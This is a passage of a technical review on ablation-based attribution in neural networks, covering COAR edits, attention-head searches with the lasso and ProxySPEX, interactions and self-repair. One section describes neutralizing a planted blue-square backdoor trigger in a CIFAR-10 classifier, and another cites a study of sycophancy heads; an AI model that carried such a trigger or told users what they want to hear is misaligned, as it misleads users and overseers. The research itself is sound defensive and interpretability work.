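| Help the worst group in CelebA | 26 filters (0.1%) | 47% → 85% | 5% loss overall |
| Neutralize a planted trigger | 25 filters (1%) | 37% → 84% | at most 1% on clean images |
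| Resist text added to images | 300 weight rows (0.4%) | 51% → 89% | no loss on images without text |

**Single errors.** ResNet-50 labeled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and ablating three filters corrected the error. Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, each with its own edit. The edits lowered validation accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 of the 50,000 images. The images whose margins changed most looked like the target, such as other pen-like objects.

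Shah and colleagues also report that these edits mostly remove filters near the output, and that more than 25% of the removed filters come from just three late layers. Those three layers contain 27% of ResNet-50's filters, so that figure is weak evidence that the removals are concentrated near the output.

**Forgetting a class.** No other class lost accuracy the way "chain-link fence" did. This class-by-class comparison is more convincing than overall accuracy, since fences are only one class in 1,000. The edit also worked on sketches and artificially altered pictures. Removing 15 filters had a similar effect for three other classes ("folding chair", "military uniform" and "revolver").

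**Underperforming groups.** Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Classifiers learn to rely on the background, so they do badly on waterbirds shown on land. In CelebA, classifiers predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the difficult group is blond men. Shah and colleagues report gains comparable to those of specialized training methods, using only 10 or 20 target images. They also needed a validation set with group labels, because they chose k by the accuracy of the worst group. The CelebA edit lowered overall accuracy by five points from 96%, which more than doubled the number of errors.

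Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a small blue square to half of the airplane pictures. The network learned to associate the square with airplanes, and adding it to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They compared ten images with and without the square to find the filters responsible. After they removed those filters, the correlation between the network's outputs on images with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92. Finding the filters this way requires already knowing what the square looks like.

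**Text in images.** CLIP can mistake a household object for a taxi if the word "taxi" appears in the picture. Shah and colleagues chose which components to remove using 15 images with and without computer-generated text. Removing them also raised accuracy on photographs of real written labels from 54% to 86%.

### Why extreme scores are usually too extreme

The accuracies in the table come from running the edited networks, so they don't depend on the surrogate being right. They show that removing the chosen sets has the intended effect, which is unlikely to be luck. Removing 1% of a network's components at random does little harm, so removing eight random filters probably wouldn't lower one class's accuracy by 46 points.

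The editing experiments do not compare COAR with leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one filter from an intact network, which is close to removing three, whereas COAR's weights describe networks with 1,136 filters removed. Leave-one-out scores might therefore work equally well for choosing which filters to remove in small edits, even though they predict the effects of large random ablations much less accurately.

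Shah and colleagues also don't report whether the change in margin matched the sum of the chosen weights. COAR-EDIT would work just as well if the sums were five times too large, because the scores only have to rank useful components near the top, and the validation data determine how many to remove.

The sums are probably too large. Each score is a true weight plus an estimation error, and a component is more likely to reach the top of the list if its error raises its score. Even if no filter in ResNet-50 had any effect and the scores were only normally distributed noise, the eight highest of the 22,720 scores would average about 3.6 standard errors above zero.

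The problem is milder when components have real effects. If the true weights and the errors are both normally distributed, extreme scores exceed the true weights on average by a fraction equal to the error variance divided by the variance of the true weights. The earlier rough estimate of how much ResNet-50's correlation suffers from too few ablations implies a ratio of about 0.26, so a filter chosen for one image with a score of 1.26 would have a true weight of about 1. For ResNet-18, which had many more ablations per filter, the excess is about 4%. Both figures assume plain least squares. Averaging over several target images reduces the error further. Dividing by the spread, however, favors components whose weights happen to vary little among a few images.

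More ablations would remove this kind of error but not the error from interactions between filters, which can be larger for eight filters than for two. Suppose the margin is higher by 1 only if all eight are on. With 5% of the filters ablated at random, each of the eight gets a weight of 0.70, so the predicted drop from removing them all is 5.6, while the actual drop is 1. If any one of the eight is enough to raise the margin, each gets a weight of almost zero, and none would be selected for removal.

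Sorting by score therefore favors components that depend on each other, for which the sum of the scores overestimates the effect of removing them together. It overlooks components that can replace each other.

A direct check would take little compute. One could choose the components using scores from half of the ablations, add up their weights as estimated from the other half, and compare the sum with the actual change. The second set of estimates should not share the errors that affected the selection, so any remaining gap would be due mostly to interactions. The fit should include the intact network's output to set the overall level of the weights.

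### Does locating a behavior help to change it?

Researchers disagree about whether knowing where a network produces a behavior helps with editing it. The dispute began when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that this knowledge made almost no difference for facts in language models. They located facts by causal tracing, which garbles the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restores the model's original internal values at a few neighboring layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then replaced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using ROME, an editing method that rewrites one weight matrix in a chosen layer.

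The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This is a somewhat weak test of tracing, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so the choice of layer left little variance for tracing to explain. But they also tried simple fine-tuning and other editing goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

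Shah and colleagues count their own edits as evidence for the opposing view. I think the two results are compatible, because a location has to meet different requirements in each method.

 

COAR's scores estimate the effect of zeroing a component, which is the same change COAR-EDIT makes. Causal tracing measures where a model carries a fact, but ROME can override that fact by editing any of many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

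Later work supports their doubts about edits that involve training. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads chosen for their link to truthfulness did far better than random ones. But when the edit was optimized for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five each matched the effect of fine-tuning across all the heads. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a behavior is located in the part of the model that was edited. This concern applies less to COAR-EDIT, because zeroing a filter involves no optimization.

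Poor localization methods could explain such results, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, built models in which they knew where certain facts were stored. They trained facts about fictitious authors into a random 10% of the vectors in which a model is thought to store knowledge. They then tried to remove the facts by retraining either those vectors or a different 10%. Across two models and four removal methods, retraining the vectors that held the facts did not give a significantly better balance between forgetting them and keeping the model's other knowledge.

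The components that matter for a task can also change as the model trains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned only the 800 components that seemed most important for a task. On arithmetic, this worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but no better than fine-tuning 800 random components. The important components had changed during training, especially in the attention layers. Fine-tuning the components that were important after an ordinary fine-tuning run gave substantially better results. COAR-EDIT avoids this problem because it does no training.

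Most of the evidence for localization comes from stricter tests of whether knowledge is really gone. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited the sports that language models associate with particular athletes, then retrained the models on the correct answers for half of the athletes. Up to 63% of the original answers for the other half came back when the edited components had been chosen by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% when the edits targeted the layers that look up facts about an athlete. They argue that methods based on a component's effect on the output tend to find the parts that express a fact, so editing those parts leaves the stored fact intact.

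Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used a similar design to Lee and colleagues but got a more favorable result. They stored invented people's personal data in known weights, then applied a simple removal method that was given those locations. The model forgot the data well. After further training on other personal data, it leaked fewer email addresses than models treated with the three other methods, though the best conventional method was equally good at preventing leaks of phone and driver's license numbers.

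Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups built their models. Boglioni and colleagues stored the data to keep and the data to forget in separate weights, so restricting the changes to the right weights protected the rest. Lee and colleagues trained all of the model's weights on the facts to keep. They also compared the true location with a random one under the same removal method, which isolates the value of location better than comparing different methods.

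Like Shah and colleagues, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected components, in this case attention heads, can remove a targeted capability. But Guo and colleagues' concern also applies to COAR, because it scores components by their effect on the output. The model may need the eight filters to name a chain-link fence but not to recognize one. If so, a little retraining could restore the class. Shah and colleagues tested the edit on unfamiliar pictures of fences, but not after retraining.

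## Attention heads in language models: with and without interactions

For each word in a text, an attention head computes how relevant the preceding words are and passes on a mix of information from the most relevant ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

A thousand or so attention heads is a manageable number for a surrogate, compared with the 55,552 components in COAR's test of Phi-2. Two recent methods zero the outputs of random sets of heads and fit surrogates to the results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues) adds up the heads' separate effects and treats everything else, including interactions, as noise. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes interactions in the surrogate.

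### Searching for a skill's heads with the lasso

Bair and colleagues look for the few heads that a model needs for a particular skill, such as solving math problems. The obvious approach is a greedy search, which ablates (switches off) each head one at a time to find the one whose loss hurts performance most. It leaves that head off and repeats the search over the remaining heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, five rounds take 5,120 evaluations, each of which runs the model on a set of questions.

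Their own method needs far fewer:

1. Draw random masks that each ablate between 1% and 5% of the heads.
2. Record the model's accuracy under each mask. For math and code, this means running it on 100 questions.
3. Fit a lasso regression that predicts the accuracy from the mask.
4. Ablate the five heads whose removal lowers the predicted accuracy most, and measure the accuracy on the full test set.

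Unlike a datamodel or a COAR surrogate, this one describes average performance on a task.

Besides additivity, the method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a small number k of the N heads matter much for the skill. Bair and colleagues claim only that the influence of these few heads is approximately linear. Interactions go into the regression's error term.

Sparsity allows the number of masks to be smaller than the number of heads. There are about 9 trillion ways to choose five of 1,024 heads, so finding the right five takes at least 43 yes-or-no questions. For k of N heads, the number of questions grows roughly as k log(N/k), so doubling the number of heads when k is five adds only about five questions. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, has a similar result for regression. If the output is a sum with only k nonzero terms out of N, a number of random measurements proportional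 to k log(N/k) is enough to recover them. Bair and colleagues use this result as informal motivation, since a language model is not linear.

The masks also have to cover the heads evenly. If each of 100 masks ablated each head independently with a probability of 2%, the average head would be ablated twice, but about 13% of the heads would never be ablated, and the regression could not estimate their effects. Bair and colleagues therefore use balanced sampling, which ablates every head in about the same number of masks.

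The math experiment on Llama-3.1-8B used 100 masks, each ablating 2% of the heads. Each head is therefore ablated only about twice, each time alongside about 20 others. With so little data, the regression can detect only very large effects, but some heads do have effects that large. Ablating one of them lowers accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 28 percentage points.

### What five heads can do

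The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on a skill after Bair and colleagues ablated the five heads they had found for it. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Heads | Math (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
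| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |

Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 83% to 22% on math, and Qwen-2.5-14B lost its coding ability completely. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its math score by only 6 points, so the method finds heads that matter for particular skills. But those heads are not sufficient, since the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a skill and ablated most of the others.

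*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar concentration for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Ablating five heads removed 61% of the model's benefit from repetition, while ablating matched random sets typically removed 0.5%.

The math results do not support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models concentrate their skills in fewer heads. The larger Llama models lost more points partly because their original scores were higher. As a share of the original score, the loss falls from 69% for the smallest Llama model to 52% for the largest.

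They also compared ways of searching for the heads, using Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers are again losses in percentage points.

| Search | Evaluations | Math | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, five rounds | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Greedy, one round | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Lasso, independent masks | 100–400 | 39.5 | 9.4 | 85.4 | 28.3 |
| Lasso, balanced masks | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

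The lasso with balanced masks performs almost as well as the five-round search on three of the four skills while using up to 50 times fewer evaluations, but it performs much worse on rhyming.

This saving counts only the final run, and tuning reduces it. The number of masks and the share of heads to ablate need tuning for each model and skill. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with three values for each and testing every combination. That takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than the one-round greedy search needs and about a third of what the five-round search needs.

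### Signs of interactions in the additive results

Bair and colleagues do not test additivity directly. They argue that the linear approximation must be valid because the method reliably finds the heads behind a skill. But finding those heads only requires that their coefficients stand out, which can happen even if sums of the coefficients predict poorly. Some indirect checks using the paper's numbers suggest that the heads interact.

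Comparing the two greedy searches is one way to check whether the heads' effects add up. The one-round search measures each head in the intact model and selects the five whose removal does the most damage, while the five-round search measures the remaining heads again after each removal. If effects added up, a head would have the same effect in every round and both searches would choose the same heads. They agree on three of the five heads for math, two for rhyming, and only one each for code and swearing. Some mismatches could be near-ties, since accuracy on 100 questions changes in steps of a whole point. But near-ties would not explain why removing the heads from the five-round search does so much more damage, with an extra 16 points lost on rhyming.

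The two most important math heads in Llama-3.1-8B, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16, also seem to interact. Ablating the first lowers the score by 28 points, if the paper lists heads in the order they were removed. The one-round search ranks the second as even more damaging, so if their effects simply added up, ablating both should lower the score by at least about 56 points. It lowers it by 35. The ranking may come from a sample of only 100 questions, so this estimate is rough. Still, it fits earlier research cited by Bair and colleagues, which found that one of these heads attends mainly to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A calculation needs both numbers, so losing either head is enough to spoil it.

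Additivity fails most clearly for heads that the model needs for almost everything. Ablating either of two heads in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowers its math score from 78.5% to about 1%. Additivity would predict a loss of 154 points from ablating both, which is impossible because accuracy cannot fall below zero. This is the threshold problem from the earlier discussion of outputs. Bair and colleagues filter these "universal heads" out of their lists, but the random masks still include them.

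The regression could hardly have detected interactions between particular heads anyway. If each mask ablates 2% of the heads, a given pair is ablated together in only one mask out of 2,500, so a set of 100 masks probably includes none that ablates both math heads.

### From coded masks to trees

Detecting an interaction requires masks that often ablate several of its members together, and a way to search the possible combinations. In SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method for masking words, the masks sort the Fourier coefficients into 256 groups and reveal only the sum of each group. Since few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.

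To find out which parts that coefficient involves, SPEX flips a chosen set of mask entries and runs the model again. The sum changes sign if the interaction includes an odd number of the flipped parts, and stays the same otherwise. After enough tests, the pattern of signs identifies the interaction. The error-correcting code keeps the number of tests low and allows for noise.

With 100 parts, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model. Butler and colleagues reduced this roughly tenfold by using what they call hierarchy: large interactions usually come with large effects of their subsets. In their tests on movie reviews and captioned images, when they removed one member from one of the largest interactions, the effect of the smaller set was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. The toy network has the same property, since its pair effect of −0.75 comes with a single effect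 of 1.25 for each ear filter.

Their method, ProxySPEX, works like this:

1. Draw random masks that keep each part with a probability of one half, and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree divides the masks according to one entry, then divides each group according to another, and so on, and predicts the average output of each final group. Each further tree fits the errors that the earlier ones have left.
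3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, about 200 in the tests on text and images. If it improves the predictions, estimate these coefficients again by regression.
4. Search the resulting formula for the best set of parts to keep or remove.

Suppose the first tree for the toy network splits on ear filter B and then on ear filter C. It predicts a margin of −0.5 with both off, 3.5 with only one on, and 4.5 with both on. Switching on C adds 4 if B is off and 1 if B is on. The coefficient of C is half the average of these two numbers, which is 1.25, and the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of their difference, (1 − 4)/4 = −0.75. Both match the exact expansion. The remaining errors are −0.5 whenever the fur filter A is off and 0.5 whenever it is on, so a second tree that splits on A gives the missing coefficient of 0.5. In practice, ProxySPEX uses hundreds or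 thousands of trees, each of which corrects a small part of the remaining error.

The example also shows why trees need hierarchy. A tree chooses each split by how much that split alone reduces the error, so it finds the pair only because B has an effect of its own. If the output were 1 when exactly one of two parts is on and 0 otherwise, a first split on either part would not reduce the error, so the tree would have no basis for choosing it. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that ProxySPEX does badly when large interactions occur without smaller ones. They tested for hierarchy among words and image patches but not among attention heads.

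With a linear surrogate, the last step only requires sorting the weights, but interactions make it harder. Suppose filter A added 1.5 to the margin instead of 1, and we could keep only two of the three filters. The best choice would be A and one ear filter, which would give a margin of 4.5. Sorting the linear weights would instead select both ear filters, which would give a margin of only 4.

ProxySPEX avoids this mistake by rewriting its surrogate as a sum of plain products such as bc and giving each product its own 0-or-1 variable. Constraints force that variable to be 1 exactly when all the members of the product are on. This turns the search into an integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Because the surrogate has so few terms, solving the program takes little time compared with running the model.

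*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that computes interaction scores directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients. According to the paper, ProxySPEX keeps only the smallest set of coefficients that holds 95% of the total squared weight. Raising this threshold brings its results closer to ProxySHAP's but takes much more computation.

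### History questions with half the heads missing

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B with 231 multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They used 120 questions for fitting and 111 for testing. They studied three groups of three layers separately, so each surrogate covered 96 heads. For each group, they drew 5,000 random masks that kept about half of the heads, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

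Butler and colleagues fitted ProxySPEX and a lasso to the same masks and used each to choose which heads to keep. A third method took the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size. ProxySPEX's choices gave the highest test accuracy in every comparison. Their conference poster lists the gains, apparently measured against the lasso.

| Layers | Gain with 50% of heads kept | With 66% kept | With 83% kept |
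|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| 14–16 | 6 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| 30–32 | 1 point | 3 points | 3 points |

With 111 test questions, one percentage point is about one question, so most of these gains come from six questions or fewer. The 11-point gain is more substantial. All nine differences have the same sign, which is encouraging, though they are not independent.

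The poster also divides the squared Fourier coefficients into single effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers.

| Layers | Single effects | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Because each mask keeps a head with probability one half, these figures are also shares of variance. The best linear surrogate could explain 80% of the variance in ProxySPEX's predictions for the first three layers, but only 51% for the last three.

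In the last layers, most of the interaction is between heads in the same layer, although two thirds of all possible pairs combine heads from different layers. If every interaction involved only two heads, the average squared effect would be about eight times as large for pairs within a layer as for pairs across layers. In the first three layers, it would be only 1.4 times as large.

The experiment's design creates some of the interaction within layers. After ablating heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the layer's remaining heads to compensate, so removing one head strengthens the others. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is small, since in a layer of 32 heads whose contributions otherwise add up, the scaling would create interactions worth less than 4% of the variance.

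A larger uncertainty is that the percentages describe the trees rather than the model. Butler and colleagues do not report how well the trees predict the model's accuracy when new sets of heads are masked. Accuracy also counts each answer as either right or wrong, and this scoring itself creates interactions.

Modeling interactions improves accuracy most in the first layers, even though interactions have the smallest share there. This can happen because each share is relative to how much the output varies in that group. If ablating heads in the last three layers hardly affects the answers, modeling interactions there can improve accuracy only slightly, even if their share is large.

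### Comparing the two methods on math

Bair and colleagues also ran ProxySPEX on their own task, finding the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal does most damage on GSM8K.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 points | 61.2 points |
| Lasso | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 points | 61.2 points |
| Lasso | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 points | 46.1 points |

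The lasso with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, even though it searched more than ten times as many heads. Bair and colleagues conclude that modeling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose.

They are probably right for that purpose, but the comparison is uneven. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it had a tenth of the masks that Butler and colleagues used for the same number of heads. It also had an advantage, because Bair and colleagues restricted it to layers 14 to 16, which contain the two most important math heads, and so had already done much of the search. The results also vary between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the lasso with 300 evaluations caused an average loss of 52.4 points on GSM8K, 11 more than in this comparison.

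Even a fair version of this test would not show whether a sum of separate effects describes the model well, because finding five damaging heads is much easier than predicting the output for any set of heads. In one of Bair and colleagues' runs, the first head alone accounted for 28 of the 48 points lost, so a surrogate can succeed by ranking one or two heads correctly, even if it gets the rest wrong. Something like this happened with 300 evaluations, where the lasso's top five included on average only about half of the top five from the one-round greedy search.

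The two methods also describe the model under different conditions. Bair and colleagues' masks remove a few percent of all heads. Butler and colleagues' masks remove half the heads in a few layers, so they often remove a head together with its backups. Whether half the heads can be pruned without losing accuracy depends on which heads are removed together, but removing one essential head is often enough to destroy a skill.

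A better comparison would fit both surrogates to the same masks and measure the variance they explain on new masks, at several ablation fractions. Butler and colleagues made this comparison at one ablation fraction for words, sentences and image patches. ProxySPEX's R² was typically 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's, and the gap grew as more masks were used. Neither paper reports this comparison for attention heads.

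### Measuring interactions by joint ablation

Researchers can also measure an interaction without a surrogate, by ablating two groups of components separately and then together. Several papers from 2026 do this and find joint effects ranging from a fraction of the sum of the separate effects to almost twice that sum.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences about two people that the model has to complete with the right name. Ablating three heads that write the name, along with eight heads that can back them up, did 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the separate effects.

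Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the same task in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They divided the model's 144 heads into a known circuit of 26 and the other 118, and ablated heads by replacing their outputs with the ones they produce for an altered sentence. They then measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Ablating the circuit lowered this difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44 (as noted earlier), but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. On 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs, ablating all the heads lowered the difference less than ablating just the circuit.

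*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) combines attention heads with neurons from the layers between them, in language models trained for medicine. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, their joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The interactions in the other models were small, and the paper does not interpret them because each was measured only once. The AlphaMed-8B interaction was also measured only once.

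*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect of the top six heads was about a fifth of the sum of their separate effects. For the top ten, the joint effect was close to the sum for one type of sycophancy and well above it for two others.

| Components ablated together | Joint effect divided by the sum of separate effects | Source |
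|---|---|---|
| Three name-writing heads and eight backups, GPT-2 small | 1.9 | Gong and colleagues |
| Circuit and all other heads, GPT-2 small | 0.59 | *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* |
| Heads and neurons, AlphaMed-8B | 0.76 | *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* |
| Top six sycophancy heads | 0.17–0.24 | *Gotta Catch them all* |
| Top ten sycophancy heads | 0.96–1.48 | *Gotta Catch them all* |

A ratio below 1, meaning a joint effect smaller than the sum, is more typical of heads that need each other, like the two math heads in Llama-3.1-8B. When heads can replace each other, as the two ear filters can, the joint effect exceeds the sum, and the backups in GPT-2 small fit this pattern. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* and *Gotta Catch them all* interpret ratios below 1 as signs of redundancy or mutual compensation. This confusion probably arises because redundancy does produce such ratios when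 one starts with everything switched off and switches parts on, since the second of two redundant parts then adds little. Butler and colleagues use "redundant" in this sense.

The sycophancy figures have another problem. The paper measures an ablation's effect by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after it. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change, so two equal changes in the same direction produce four times the divergence of one, and two equal changes in opposite directions produce none. If the ratios use this measure, they could differ from 1 even in an additive network.

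Interactions may be strongest among the heads that matter most. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by synergy, a measure of how much they contribute jointly rather than redundantly. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads did much more damage than adding it to random heads or the most redundant ones.

The size of an interaction also depends on the size of the intervention. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect in two ways, by disrupting it in a run on the original text and by restoring it in a run on an altered text. In an additive network, the two results would be equal. When the only alteration was changing one word from singular to plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. With larger changes to the text, the correlation fell to 0.51 for the name task in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the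 larger GPT-2 medium. They also prove an upper bound on the difference between the two measurements, which shrinks as the changes inside the network get smaller and is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly.

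## Networks that compensate for removed components

GPT-2 small's backup heads, which made joint ablation do 1.9 times the expected damage, were discovered by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) were tracing how the model picks the right name to end a sentence about two people. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands a drink to someone, the right name is "Mary". Three late attention heads copy the right name to the output. To check whether they had found all such heads, Wang and colleagues ablated the three together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. They expected the model to fail, but the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one fell by only 5%.

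In self-repair, later parts of the network change their outputs after an ablation and partly compensate for the removed component. This creates interactions between components, because the effect of removing a head then depends on which later components are still there.

### From three heads to whole layers

After the ablation, Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads that now had the strongest direct effect on the output. Only four closely resembled the original three heads. Two others copied both names equally, and the last two favored the wrong name.

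When Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation, the difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' direct contribution to it roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does protect the answer.

Backup heads explain only part of the compensation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that three of the four heads that most resemble the originals have about the same effect whether or not the originals are present. The effect of a head that normally pushes towards the wrong name changes much more. Ablating this head raises the difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but lowers the difference by 0.27 once the three name-writing heads are removed.

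McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays, they replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation using direct effects. A layer's direct effect is how much it adds to the top answer's logit without going through later layers. This can be calculated because each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. They compared the direct effect lost by ablating an attention layer with the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle of the network, those changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

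Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to work with parts missing. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates, and it was trained without dropout, so the compensation must have another cause, at least in that model.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the study to single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

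The researchers found that networks in several model families compensated for the removal of many late heads, but usually made up for only part of what was lost. They give no overall percentage because the amount of compensation varied so much from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes even improved the prediction.

### Three mechanisms

One mechanism is a true backup, a later head that does the same job when the first one is missing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do a given job, and that the first to do it also signals that the job is done. As evidence, they gave the backups in GPT-2 small the input that the name-writing heads normally receive, and the backups began copying names. But they note that the network doesn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some basic kinds of head.

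In a second mechanism, removing a component also removes an opposing effect. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues saw this in MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. In earlier parts of the network, other attention layers did much of the compensating, but at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers that subtracted less.

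Rushing and Nanda traced part of this compensation to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect, though which neuron did so varied by prompt.

The third mechanism needs no reaction from any component. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the running total by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division magnifies everything that is left. With S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that, if nothing else responds,

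change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Elsewhere they say the rescaling accounts for 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the number as a rough guide, and it may be too high because they counted negative percentages as zero.

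The measured effect of normalization also depends on the choice of output. Rescaling multiplies margins and logits by the same factor, but margins are usually smaller, so they change less. With a margin of 3 in the example above, the first term would be only 0.06. This may be one reason why later studies, which mostly record differences between logits, attribute less to normalization. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Changes in other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of this, and heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict accounted for another 0.32. That leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

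COAR also records margins, which should limit the effect. The effect cannot occur in the ResNets, because their normalization divisors stay fixed after training.

### What newer models show

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how much the logit difference between the two names fell on 2,000 new sentences.

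| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Actual drop | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models did slightly better after the damage than before it, while the largest recovered only a third of the loss. One reason is that the heads that suppress the predicted name are weaker in the larger models, so losing their suppression offsets less of the damage. These heads cancel about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

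Many attention heads in a large model may respond to a removal in ways that partly cancel, so a small total change doesn't imply few interactions. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the changes in all the other attention heads added up to only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their normal outputs, the drop grew by 0.30. The comparison covers one task and one trained model per size.

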